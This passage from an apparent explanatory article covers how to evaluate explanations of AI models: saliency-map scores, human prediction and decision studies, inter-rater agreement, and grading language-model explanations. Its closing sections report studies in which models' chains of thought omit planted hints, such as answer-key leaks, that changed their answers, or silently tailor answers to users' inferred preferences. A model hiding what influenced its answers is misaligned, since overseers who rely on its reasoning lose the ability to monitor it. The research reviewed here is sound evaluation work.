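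The table includes three other scores. "Top word flips" is the share of sentences in which removing the highest-ranked word changes the decision. The deletion correlation compares the ranking with the effect of removing each word separately. The insertion correlation measures how steadily the model's score rises as the words are put back, starting with the least important.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Top word flips | Deletion correlation | Insertion correlation |
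|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 23.0% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 16.9% | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| Gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 | 10.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Occlusion gets a perfect deletion correlation because both occlusion and the score remove one word at a time and record the change. The random explanation ranks first on the insertion correlation, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a fundamental flaw in that score.

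Disagreements like these also appear in recent work on images. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) compares seven methods for vision transformers and groups five such scores under "correctness". On photographs of Mexican buildings, the method AttnLRP came last on insertion, with 0.552, but third on deletion, with 0.315, and second on two of the other scores, so the results don't clearly show how correct it is. The paper's own class-specific method, however, came first on all five.

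### What a searchable score can define

A program that searches for a high-scoring explanation may find one that exploits the score without describing the model. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this and found little. The searched explanations did reasonably well on most other scores, and on several they kept their lead when random noise disturbed the ranking. Zhou and Shah therefore recommend using the search as an explanation method.

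Their test with planted words gives more reason for caution. They assigned random labels to the reviews and inserted a word or sentence that revealed the label, so that the model had to use it. When they planted a single word, the search, LIME and occlusion always found it. For longer insertions in both classes, 67% of the search's top-ranked words were planted, compared with 72% for LIME and occlusion and 70% for gradients. Gradients did slightly better than the search here, though they had scored far below it on comprehensiveness.

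In a deletion test, a method has everything it needs to calculate its own grade, so it can search for the explanation that scores highest. It cannot do this in a test with planted features, because only the grader knows which words were planted.

Before adopting a property score, the task setter can ask whether they would accept the highest-scoring explanation as the right answer. If they would, the score is a complete definition of a good explanation, and there is little reason to use LIME or SHAP when a search gets closer to the target. Comparing LIME and SHAP on that score only shows how well each approximates the search. If the task setter would reject the highest-scoring explanation, perhaps because it depends on the model's reaction to broken sentences, the score leaves out part of what they mean by a good explanation, and that part has to be added to the task definition.

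Rawal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for tabular data. The same fitting problem yields LIME or SHAP, depending on the choice of altered records. It can also serve as a score, in which case no other method can score better than the one that solves it.

### When a property test is the better choice

A property test is better than an expected map when the property is what the user wants to know. For example, an engineer who worries about mud on a camera needs to know how the network's output changes when part of the image is covered. The filling should then look like mud rather than be neutral, and the strange images this produces are the kind the network will face in use.

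Property tests, each suited to a different question, are also useful when many explanations could be right or when nobody can determine the right one for the network in use.

| Question | Test | Settings to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the output if this part is missing? | Deletion | The filling, the step size and the output to measure |
| Can a new model manage without this part? | Remove-and-retrain | The filling, the shares to remove and the number of training runs |
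| Does the map depend on what the network learned? | Randomised weights | The order of layers, the measure of similarity and the required change |
| Do the top features help predict the output for real cases? | AXE | The number of features, the number of neighbours and how to measure similarity |

Deletion is the closest fit for the general question of which regions a network uses, but testing with a single filling for the deleted regions is not enough. The task setter should choose several fillings before seeing the results, and treat one method's lead over another as undecided if it depends on one of them. The saliency method should also have passed a test with planted features on similar images, since a deletion score can favour a method simply because the score and the method use the same filling.

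A raw property score also needs a scale. Random explanations set the lower end, and a search for high-scoring explanations can estimate the upper end. In the film reviews, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.218 and the search reached 0.740. LIME's 0.682 is therefore 89% of the way from the random score to the search score, while the 0.327 for gradients is only 21% of the way. With a pass mark of 0.75, every explanation in the experiment would have failed, including the one found by the search.

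## Testing and rating explanations with people

A program can run every test in the previous section without human participants. To learn whether people can use a saliency map, researchers have to ask them something, and what they ask determines how much a participant's taste can affect the result. The table uses the classifier that labels a husky in snow as a wolf as its example.

| Request | What makes an answer right | What taste can affect |
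|---|---|---|
| "Which explanation is better?" | Nothing outside the participant | The whole answer |
| "Predict what the model will say" | The classifier's actual output | How participants read the maps and how hard they try |
| "Make this decision", such as whether to use the classifier to count wolves in winter | The facts about the animals and the payoff of each choice | How participants use the maps, and the researcher's choice of payoffs |

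People asked to compare two maps will probably prefer the one that outlines the animal, and there is no correct answer to check that preference against. People asked to predict the label for another husky in snow may not like the snow map any better, but they will do badly if they ignore it. In the decision task, people who ignore it will install a camera that counts dogs as wolves.

### Predicting the model's output

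In forward simulation, a person predicts a model's output from the input and the explanation. The researcher has to hide the output and choose a task that people can't solve without the explanation. Such tasks are hard to design with photographs. If a classifier labels 90% of animal photographs correctly, a participant who ignores the saliency maps and names each animal will predict about 90% of its outputs.

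*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using synthetic curves that nobody could recognise. Each curve had 200 points and moved up and down at random. A program added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) over a stretch of 30 points. The random movements produced bumps of similar size, so the added peak or valley was hard to find by eye. The "AI" was not a real model and always gave the class that the program had built in, so the researchers knew exactly what the right explanation was.

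A heatmap over the curve highlighted a stretch of 30 points, with some noise to make it look like the output of a real attribution method. For one group of participants, the highlighted stretch matched the location of the added peak or valley. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways until it overlapped the true stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Even a perfect heatmap did not reveal the class, because it showed where the peak or valley was, but not which of the two it was.

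The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, practised predicting the AI's answers for 20 curves and saw its answer after each prediction. They then predicted its answers for 20 more curves without feedback. Half of the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would give an accuracy of .50.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Participants | Average accuracy | Correct out of 20 | Standard deviation |
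|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 13.8 | .237 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 12.5 | .179 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 10.9 | .131 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 10.5 | .125 |

Before collecting the data, Baer and colleagues chose a margin of .10, or two extra errors in 20 curves, as the smallest loss of accuracy that would matter. For each pair of groups, they then ran one test for any loss at all and another for whether the data ruled out a loss as large as the margin.

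| Comparison | Loss of accuracy | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | .066 | −.017 to .148 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | .146 | .070 to .222 | Loss |
| 100% to 55% | .165 | .090 to .240 | Loss |
| 85% to 70% | .081 | .019 to .142 | Loss |
| 70% to 55% | .019 | −.032 to .070 | No loss as large as .10 |

The comparison between 100% and 85% is inconclusive because the interval includes both no loss and a loss of nearly three errors in 20. Baer and colleagues call the three clear losses "meaningful" because each is statistically significant and could exceed the margin. But all three intervals begin below .10, so the study does not prove that any of the losses is as large as .10.

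They read the flat stretch between 70% and 55% as a sign of a threshold somewhere above 70%, below which further errors in the heatmap make no difference. But there may simply have been almost no accuracy left to lose, since the group at 70% was already only .044 above guessing and a further loss of .10 would have pushed it below chance.

People who used heatmaps with 70% overlap did little better than guess, even though such heatmaps would pass the common intersection over union threshold of 0.5. Two stretches of equal length that overlap by 70% have an intersection over union of 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. This comparison is only approximate because it ignores the noise in the heatmaps. People might also tolerate the same error better in a photograph, where they can recognise the object.

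### Right predictions and wrong rules

Scores were split among the 51 participants who saw fully correct heatmaps, which the averages don't show. Twenty-three of them correctly predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 answers, a score that guessing would produce about 0.6% of the time, while many of the rest stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less accurate heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

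Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern that the AI used. Among the 23 good predictors, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 reported no pattern. Those with wrong descriptions may have learned to link the shape under the highlight to a class without working out the rule, or they may have known the rule and lacked the words for it. Each person gave only one written answer, which is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

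Some people also named the right rule but predicted poorly. At 85%, 17 people named it, slightly more than at 100%, but 9 of those 17 predicted fewer than 16 answers correctly. Some of them presumably knew what to look for but looked a few points to one side of it. A task setter should therefore test prediction if users need to foresee outputs, and test whether users can name the rule if they need to report a fault to a developer.

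Participants also rated five statements, such as that they understood how the AI works. At 100% overlap, the ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy, between .28 and .43. At lower overlaps, most correlations were close to zero. About 40% of participants at 70% overlap and 37% of those at 55% agreed that they understood the AI, although their groups' accuracy was barely better than chance.

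At 70% and 55%, the missing correlation is weak evidence against the ratings. If everyone guessed on 20 curves, luck would produce a standard deviation of .11 in accuracy. The observed values were .131 and .125, so there were hardly any real differences in ability for the ratings to correlate with. The evidence is stronger at 85%, where accuracy varied more and several people predicted well, but their ratings did not distinguish them from the others.

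Every group in the experiment saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. The AI also always gave the right class. If a real classifier used a bad rule, an accurate heatmap of that rule could confuse people who assume the classifier is sensible.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Judging whether the written descriptions were right could have reintroduced personal taste. To limit this, Baer and colleagues defined three categories based on the known rule. An answer was "correct" if it named local peaks or valleys, "incorrect" if it named another property of the curve, and "none" if it reported no pattern or described only the heatmap. Two coders separately sorted all 200 answers and agreed on 173 (86.5%).

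Part of that agreement would have happened by chance, because most of the answers were wrong. After settling their differences, the coders had labeled 126 answers "incorrect" and put 37 in each of the other two categories. Two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would both choose "incorrect" for .63 × .63 = 40% of the answers, and would agree on each of the other labels for about 3%. In total, they would agree on roughly 47% of the answers.

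Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the coders achieved:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

The coders' results give a kappa of (.865 − .47) / (1 − .47) = .745, the value Baer and colleagues report. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance would produce.

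A second coding of the same answers shows why the raw percentage can mislead. The coders also noted whether each answer described only the heatmap, and they agreed on 194 of 200 (97%), but kappa was .841, not much higher than before. Only 23 answers were of this kind, so two people who nearly always wrote "no" would agree most of the time. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about .81. At that level, the 86.5% from the first coding would have meant a kappa of only about .3.

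Kappa depends on the categories as well as on the coders. A participant at 55% overlap might accurately describe a trend under the misplaced highlight, and coders might differ on whether to reward the careful reading. Under the definition, this answer is "incorrect" because the AI did not use the trend. The coders could still disagree about vague wording, such as a bare mention of "peaks", but they did not have to judge how good the answer was. If they had rated its quality from 1 to 5, they would have had no known rule to follow.

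### Decisions with a payoff

Forward simulation assumes that predicting the model is useful, but a doctor usually needs to decide what to do about a patient. Guo and colleagues turn such a task into a test by specifying the state (the unknown fact that matters), the actions a person can choose, and the payoff for each combination of action and state.

In the paper's medical example, the state is whether a patient has a disease, and the action is whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. Not doing one has a payoff of 0.5 either way. A doctor who wants the highest average payoff should therefore do a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

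These definitions make it possible to calculate the most that any explanation could add. Suppose that 40% of patients have the disease. Without looking at individual patients, the best policy is never to do a biopsy, for an average payoff of 0.50. Now suppose that the X-rays, if read perfectly, divide the patients into two equal groups, with a 70% risk in one and a 10% risk in the other. The best policy is then to do a biopsy only in the high-risk group:

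*½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.60*

The X-rays are worth at most 0.10. A saliency map cannot raise that limit, because it depends only on the X-ray and the model's prediction, which itself depends only on the X-ray. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker, who already extracts everything from the X-ray, gains nothing from the map. The map can help real doctors only because they overlook things in the X-ray.

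For a real collection of chest X-rays and patient records, they estimate the limit at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff available without looking at individual patients. They recommend doing this calculation before recruiting participants. If even perfect use of the X-rays would add almost nothing, a study of saliency maps on that task will find little benefit, however good the maps are. The researcher next measures how people decide without explanations, since an explanation cannot add what they already know. The researcher then gives some of them the explanation and measures the change.

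Guo and colleagues applied this method to two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided decisions left a lot of room for improvement. Heatmaps from LIME raised their accuracy by .10, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by .07. The 95% intervals overlap (.07 to .13 and .03 to .10), so it is unclear whether the content of the LIME heatmaps added anything. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. Without the random heatmaps for comparison, the whole improvement would have looked like evidence for LIME.

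In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by more than about .02. The explanations contained little information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure.

The method can also distinguish an uninformative explanation from one that people use badly. In a third task, the decision-maker had to tell whether a language model's training data had included toxic comments, using a list of the most important features inside the model. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but they raised accuracy by only .02. In such a case, training users better would help more than improving the list. Neither this example nor the biopsy one is evidence about how people behave, because the decision-maker here was another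 language model and the unaided biopsy decisions came from a program that applied rules to radiology reports.

Choosing the payoffs requires judgement. If a missed disease is more serious, the payoff for not doing a biopsy might be 0.2 instead of 0.5. In the calculation above, the best policy without X-rays would then be to do a biopsy on everyone, for a payoff of 0.40. Perfect use of the X-rays would give ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.45, so the value of the X-rays would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. Guo and colleagues suggest checking a range of payoffs when nobody can settle on one. A payoff is written down, unlike a preference hidden in a rating, so a reader who disagrees with it can redo the calculation.

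Decision tasks apply the use standard, so a good result doesn't show that a map is faithful.

### What ratings measure

Ratings are easier to collect because the researcher doesn't need a hidden output or a known state. *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) compared ratings with a fixed benchmark of regions and words that several people had marked as important. The experiments found biases in how users rated saliency maps.

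*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared participants' ratings with their performance at predicting a classifier's accuracy, for three saliency methods. The researchers analysed the answers of 166 graduates in information and communication technology, each of whom saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 classes of photograph, participants looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated how often the classifier gets that class right. They also predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction and trust on scales from 1 to 5.

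| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Automatic scores on which it came first, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The ratings did not differ significantly between the methods. Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates of accuracy than the other two, but on single photographs its lead was significant only over LIME. The differences in performance were small, and ratings might have revealed a larger one. Still, ratings alone would have given a researcher no reason to prefer any of the methods.

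Guided Backpropagation is the most worrying case because it failed the randomised-weights test but still came first on four of the seven automatic scores, including deletion, and participants were about as satisfied with it as with Grad-CAM. Participants who used it were only about two points worse at estimating accuracy, but they may have based their estimates largely on the photographs shown next to the maps. Every participant had maps of some kind, so the experiment did not measure how well people would have done without them.

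The largest collection of ratings is PASTA, which Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) present in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. It contains 633,000 ratings of explanations for 1,000 images, produced with 20 explanation methods and seven kinds of classifier. Five people answered six questions about each explanation. The table shows how well one randomly chosen annotator agreed with the most common rating. Agreement is measured by weighted kappa, a form of kappa for ordered scales, which here counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

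| Question, in short | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain the predicted class? | .849 |
| Can the explanation be trusted? | .845 |
| Is it easy to understand? | .731 |
| Could most people understand it, whatever their background? | .748 |
| How much did it change after a slight change to the image? | .848 |
| How much did it change after a strong change to the image? | .796 |

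Agreement is high, partly because each annotator's own rating helps determine the most common one. The ratings also came from only 24 people, who each gave more than 26,000 after training that a psychologist had helped to design. Another 24 people with different training might agree just as well with one another but prefer different maps.

The question about how the annotator would explain the class measures plausibility, and it had the highest agreement of all the questions. Annotators who answered it honestly would give a low score to a map that revealed a misleading cue. Yet the 2024 version of the PASTA paper says that one of its four image collections, with cats, dogs and cars, is meant to check for such a cue, colour.

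Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a program to predict the ratings, and used it to modify RISE, the method that hides random areas of an image. RISE normally gives more weight to areas that raise the classifier's score. In the modified version, the predicted rating can partly or completely replace that score. In one of the two examples they show, replacing the score completely raised the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32, but a measure of faithfulness fell from .098 to .033. In the other, the rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness hardly changed.

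Two images are weak evidence, and faithfulness was low from the start. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that a method tuned only for approval neglects the model, and they noticed that the first map began to highlight areas for no apparent reason. They recommend combining the two goals. When the goals were combined, faithfulness fell slightly for one image and rose slightly for the other. Their program could be useful for choosing between maps that have already passed a test of faithfulness, since a doctor can't use a correct map that nobody can read.

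### Whether precise instructions increase agreement

Telling judges more exactly what to look for could reduce the role of taste. The clearest test of this idea had people mark words rather than rate explanations. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, recruited online workers to mark the important words in 100 film reviews and 100 common-sense questions. Three people marked each text under each set of instructions.

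- Vague: mark the words or parts that "support" the answer, or that are "critical for predicting" it.
- Vague with examples: the same kind of instruction, with four texts that the researchers had already marked.
- Precise: mark a word if removing it would make you less confident of the answer.

For the film reviews, people agreed most when given the precise instruction, and the examples did not increase agreement. They also marked fewer words with the precise instruction, an average of 21% of the review, compared with 29% to 38% with the vague ones. Most of these results did not hold for the common-sense questions, where agreement was already high. Chiang and Lee suggest that people share common sense but differ about what makes a film good. Precise instructions may help most where tastes differ.

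The precise instruction also changed which explanation method ranked first. Chiang and Lee compared people's marks on the reviews with the output of five methods. Under one of the vague instructions, plain gradients agreed best with people, at .42, and Integrated Gradients came third, at .39. Under the precise instruction, Integrated Gradients came first, at .47, and plain gradients stayed at .42. Whoever writes an instruction that makes judges more consistent is also setting the standard for grading explanations, and needs a reason for that standard beyond the higher kappa.

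For *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024), Huang, Kwak and colleagues collected ratings of how informative and clear some written explanations were. Online workers reached an agreement of only .139 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters. The researchers then hired graduate students, trained them with examples of low, moderate and high quality, and kept those who gave the expected answer to at least nine of ten test questions. Agreement rose to .721.

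That is a large improvement, but the raters, the training and the selection all changed at the same time. The test also removed people who did not share the researchers' view of quality. High agreement among the remaining raters shows that they had learned the same standard, but it is little evidence of whether an untrained reader would share it.

*TofuEval* (2024), which is about summaries of conversations, shows one way that training annotators can work. Kappa on three qualities rose from 0.1 to 0.3 after additional training, though 0.3 is still low. Annotators had written down reasons for their judgements of factual accuracy, and the researchers used these to tell whether a disagreement came from a mistake or from a gap in the guidelines.

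Even with detailed instructions, annotators may disagree if the question asks for a preference. In *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024), three experienced annotators rated explanations on eight dimensions and then ranked three explanations from best to worst. Despite detailed instructions, the agreement between their rankings was only .167, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers attribute this to personal preferences about how a conversation should go.

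No known experiment compares vague and precise instructions for rating saliency maps, but one would not be hard to run. Researchers could show the same maps to two randomly assigned groups, and ask one group how good each map is and the other whether most of the highlighted area lies on the part of the input that the network uses. The correct answer to the second question would have to be known for each map, for example from planted features. The researchers could then measure how often the judges are right as well as how often they agree.

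### Judges who agree and are wrong

Without a known answer, judges can have a high kappa even when they are wrong every time. Suppose that two judges have to label 100 maps "right" or "wrong". The maps are of the classifier that recognises wolves by snow, and half of them highlight the snow while the other half highlight the animal. Neither judge knows how the classifier works, so both approve all the maps that highlight the animal and reject all the maps that highlight the snow. Their observed agreement is 100% and their chance agreement is 50%, which gives a kappa of 1, although both judges have mislabelled all 100 maps.

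Adding more judges would not help if they share the same expectation, and clearer instructions would not help if they tell judges to look for the animal. A task setter can detect the problem by including maps already known to be right or wrong, with some right ones that look odd, and reporting the judges' accuracy on those maps alongside kappa.

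## Grading explanations written by language models

A saliency map can only rank the parts of an input, and a system that flags wrong words in a translation chooses from a fixed list. A language model that explains itself in sentences has no such list, so it can word the same reason in many ways. If a model turns down a loan application, for example, its explanation could be "The model refused the loan because the applicant's income is too low" or "She does not earn enough to repay this amount." Both give the same reason but share no words, so a program can't check a written explanation the way it checks the cells of a map.

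Well-written explanations are also persuasive. Low income is a sensible reason for refusing a loan, so most readers will accept an explanation that cites it, even if the model relied on the applicant's postcode. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this text gives an impression of transparency but can mislead, and that researchers should test its faithfulness before relying on it as an explanation.

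The task setter has to define the expected explanation by something other than its exact wording. Researchers have used reference texts, lists of required points, planted hints, and predictions that a good explanation should make possible.

### Similarity to a reference text

In the simplest procedure, a person writes the expected explanation and a program measures how similar the model's explanation is to it. Older scores such as ROUGE count shared words. BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, and averages the similarities. It can therefore give some credit for "earn" where the expected explanation has "income".

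Suppose the reference is the first sentence about the loan. An explanation that ends in "too high" instead of "too low" shares 11 of its 12 words but gives the opposite reason. The sentence about not earning enough is correct but shares no words with the reference. BERTScore would narrow the gap between their scores but probably still rank the wrong explanation higher, because "low" and "high" occur in similar contexts.

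*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2022) compared BERTScore with human ratings. The table shows results for explanations of answers to common-sense questions.

| Source of the explanations | BERTScore | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| WT5 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| RExC-ZS | 38.1 | 83.4 |
| RExC | 60.3 | 87.4 |
| People (the references) | – | 84.8 |

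RExC-ZS presents snippets of background knowledge as its explanation and was not trained on explanations written by people. That probably accounts for its low similarity to the references, but the raters clearly preferred it to WT5. BERTScore and the raters also ranked the two systems in opposite orders on a second task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. BERTScore did agree with the raters that the full RExC system was the best. But the raters scored RExC slightly above the references, and a similarity score penalises any difference from a reference, even an improvement.

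More fluent models make the problem worse. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* reports that scores such as ROUGE have saturated on summaries by modern language models, although the summaries still contain errors. The same could easily happen with explanations. A reference text, like a radiologist's outline, also stays the same for every model. If the reference cites income, an explanation that cites income would score well even if the model used the postcode instead.

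### A rubric of required points

A rubric lists the points the explanation must contain but doesn't prescribe the wording. For the loan, the task setter can find these points by editing the application and running the model again. Suppose the model writes, "The applicant earns too little for a loan of this size, and she has been in her job for only four months."

| Requirement | Result of editing the application | Met? |
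|---|---|---|
| Says that the low income counted against her | A higher income makes refusal much less likely | Yes |
| Says that a late payment counted against her | Deleting the late payment makes refusal much less likely | No |
| Names nothing that had no effect | A longer time in the job changes nothing | No |

The answer meets one of the three requirements. A loan officer might have approved of the remark about the new job, so the answer might have earned a different grade under a rubric based on the officer's opinion. A rubric can use any of the standards for a right explanation, so the task setter still has to choose one.

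The requirement about the late payment guards against answers that are accurate but incomplete. Santillana, in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, points out that many automatic scores check only whether each stated claim is true, which rewards a model for writing very little. "Her income is too low" makes one true claim and scores 100%, while the longer answer scores 50%. An answer that named both the income and the late payment would be more informative but could score no higher than the short one. Under the rubric, the short answer meets two of the three requirements, and only the fuller answer meets all three. Santillana demonstrates the problem with Formula 1 telemetry, from which a program can derive every fact that mattered to a decision about race strategy. Few other subjects offer such a complete list, and the loan rubric can miss factors that the task setter didn't think to test with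 an edit.

Language models now often apply rubrics, because people read slowly. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) asked a model whether explanations mentioned a hint, and its answers matched their labels 80% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a grader would match the labels by chance. In their main results, at least 80% of the explanations left the hint out, so if the labelled sample had a similar mix, a grader that always answered "not mentioned" would have done just as well.

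In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave two model graders from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, the same written rubrics for deciding whether a chain of thought stated an intention to tailor the answer to a user's preference. The graders' agreement was 0.75 on Gwet's AC1, which is similar to kappa but less affected when one category is much more common than the others. GPT-5.6-Luna found such statements more often for all 15 models, but the two graders ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A task setter could therefore trust these graders more to compare models than to decide whether one model reaches a fixed pass mark.

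Neither result shows how often a model grader's judgments would match those of a doctor or a loan officer. Two model graders may also make the same mistake, as human judges can. Gema and colleagues did remove one source of bias by hiding the final answer from the grader of the reasoning and the reasoning from the grader of the answer.

### Planting a hint

A planted hint does for text what a planted watermark does for photographs, because the researcher knows what changed the model's answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

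1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed and the new answer is the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a researcher asks 500 questions, the hint changes 100 answers to the hinted option, and 30 of those 100 explanations mention the hint. The model's score is 30/100 = 30%. The other 400 answers don't count because there is no evidence that the hint affected them, so an explanation that leaves it out may be complete. If none of those 400 explanations mentioned the hint, counting them as failures would lower the score to 30/500 = 6%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 430/500 = 86%. Either figure would mostly measure how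 often the hint changes the answer.

Some answers may also change by chance. If asking the same questions again without a hint changes 6% of the answers, or 30 out of 500, about a third of these will change to the hinted answer when there are four options. Roughly 10 of the 100 cases would then have nothing to do with the hint, and the score should be 30/90, or 33%. Young reduced this risk by setting the models' randomness to zero, but ran each question only once without a hint, so the size of any remaining effect is unknown.

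Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that cues such as suggested answers changed models' answers without appearing in the explanations. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

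Young's own results, from March 2026, cover 12 models whose weights are public and 10,276 answers that changed to the hinted option. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier score. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the higher score doesn't establish that the model improved.

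The score also depends on which text counts as the explanation. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompts asked only for a choice between four options, so a short answer that doesn't list influences is not surprising. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually isn't told about the hint. The task definition should specify which text to grade.

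### What counts as mentioning the hint

Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), shows that it isn't obvious whether an explanation "mentions the hint." Young graded the same 10,276 cases in several ways. One grader searched for telltale phrases and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. Another, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the explanation gave the hint as a reason for the answer.

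| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is B | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| A hidden tag gives B as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| The grading program expects B | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Someone got B from the answer key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

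For the professor hint, 883 explanations passed the phrase search or the panel but failed with Claude Sonnet 4, and only 2 did the reverse. A typical case might read, "The professor thinks it is B. Let me work it out myself", followed by an argument for B. Here the model mentions the professor but presents the answer as its own work. Both graders applied their definitions reasonably, but changing the definition moved Qwen3.5-27B from first to seventh among the 12 models.

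In August 2026, Gema and colleagues used a stricter definition, which asks whether the reasoning records a decision to tailor the answer. They planted a preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook, and tested 15 models with public weights. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool the model had supposedly called, for example to read the user's emails. Sometimes it was summarized plainly, and sometimes the model had to infer it from raw messages.

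The calculation separates how often answers follow the preference from how often the explanations say so. If 100 of 200 answers follow the preference and 30 of those 100 explanations state the decision to follow it, the rate of stated decisions is 0.30. The share of all 200 answers that follow the preference without stating the decision is 0.50 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.35. This share matters for oversight because a model that seldom follows the preference gives few answers with an unstated influence, even if its explanations never mention the preference.

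All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 0.08 to 0.77. Instructing the models to attribute every piece of information to its source did not reliably close the gap. A test that plants hints only in the user's message could therefore overestimate how much an agent's reasoning reveals when the agent reads emails and documents.

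The numbers may overstate how often explanations left out a cue that influenced the answer, however, because Gema and colleagues did not require the cue to have changed the answer. They counted an answer if it took a side and the model had not taken one on the same question without the cue. Each question has two sides, and the cue favoured each equally often, so answers that ignored it could still match it about half the time. The pooled share that matched the cue was between 0.43 and 0.58. Excluding questions on which the model had already taken a side should remove many accidental matches, but some of the explanations that didn't mention the cue may have been for answers it didn't influence.

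### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava object that an explanation can leave out the hint and still be faithful, because any short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model. They generated many explanations for each question and estimated how often at least one of *k* explanations mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this rate reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16 for one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 0.5 for two others. Generating more explanations hardly raised the rate for hints in hidden tags or visual markers.

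The 0.9 could arise even if most explanations omit the hint. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A user normally reads one explanation, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time. The result still supports the narrower claim that the model can mention the hint, so a single explanation may omit it because of how the model selects what to include.

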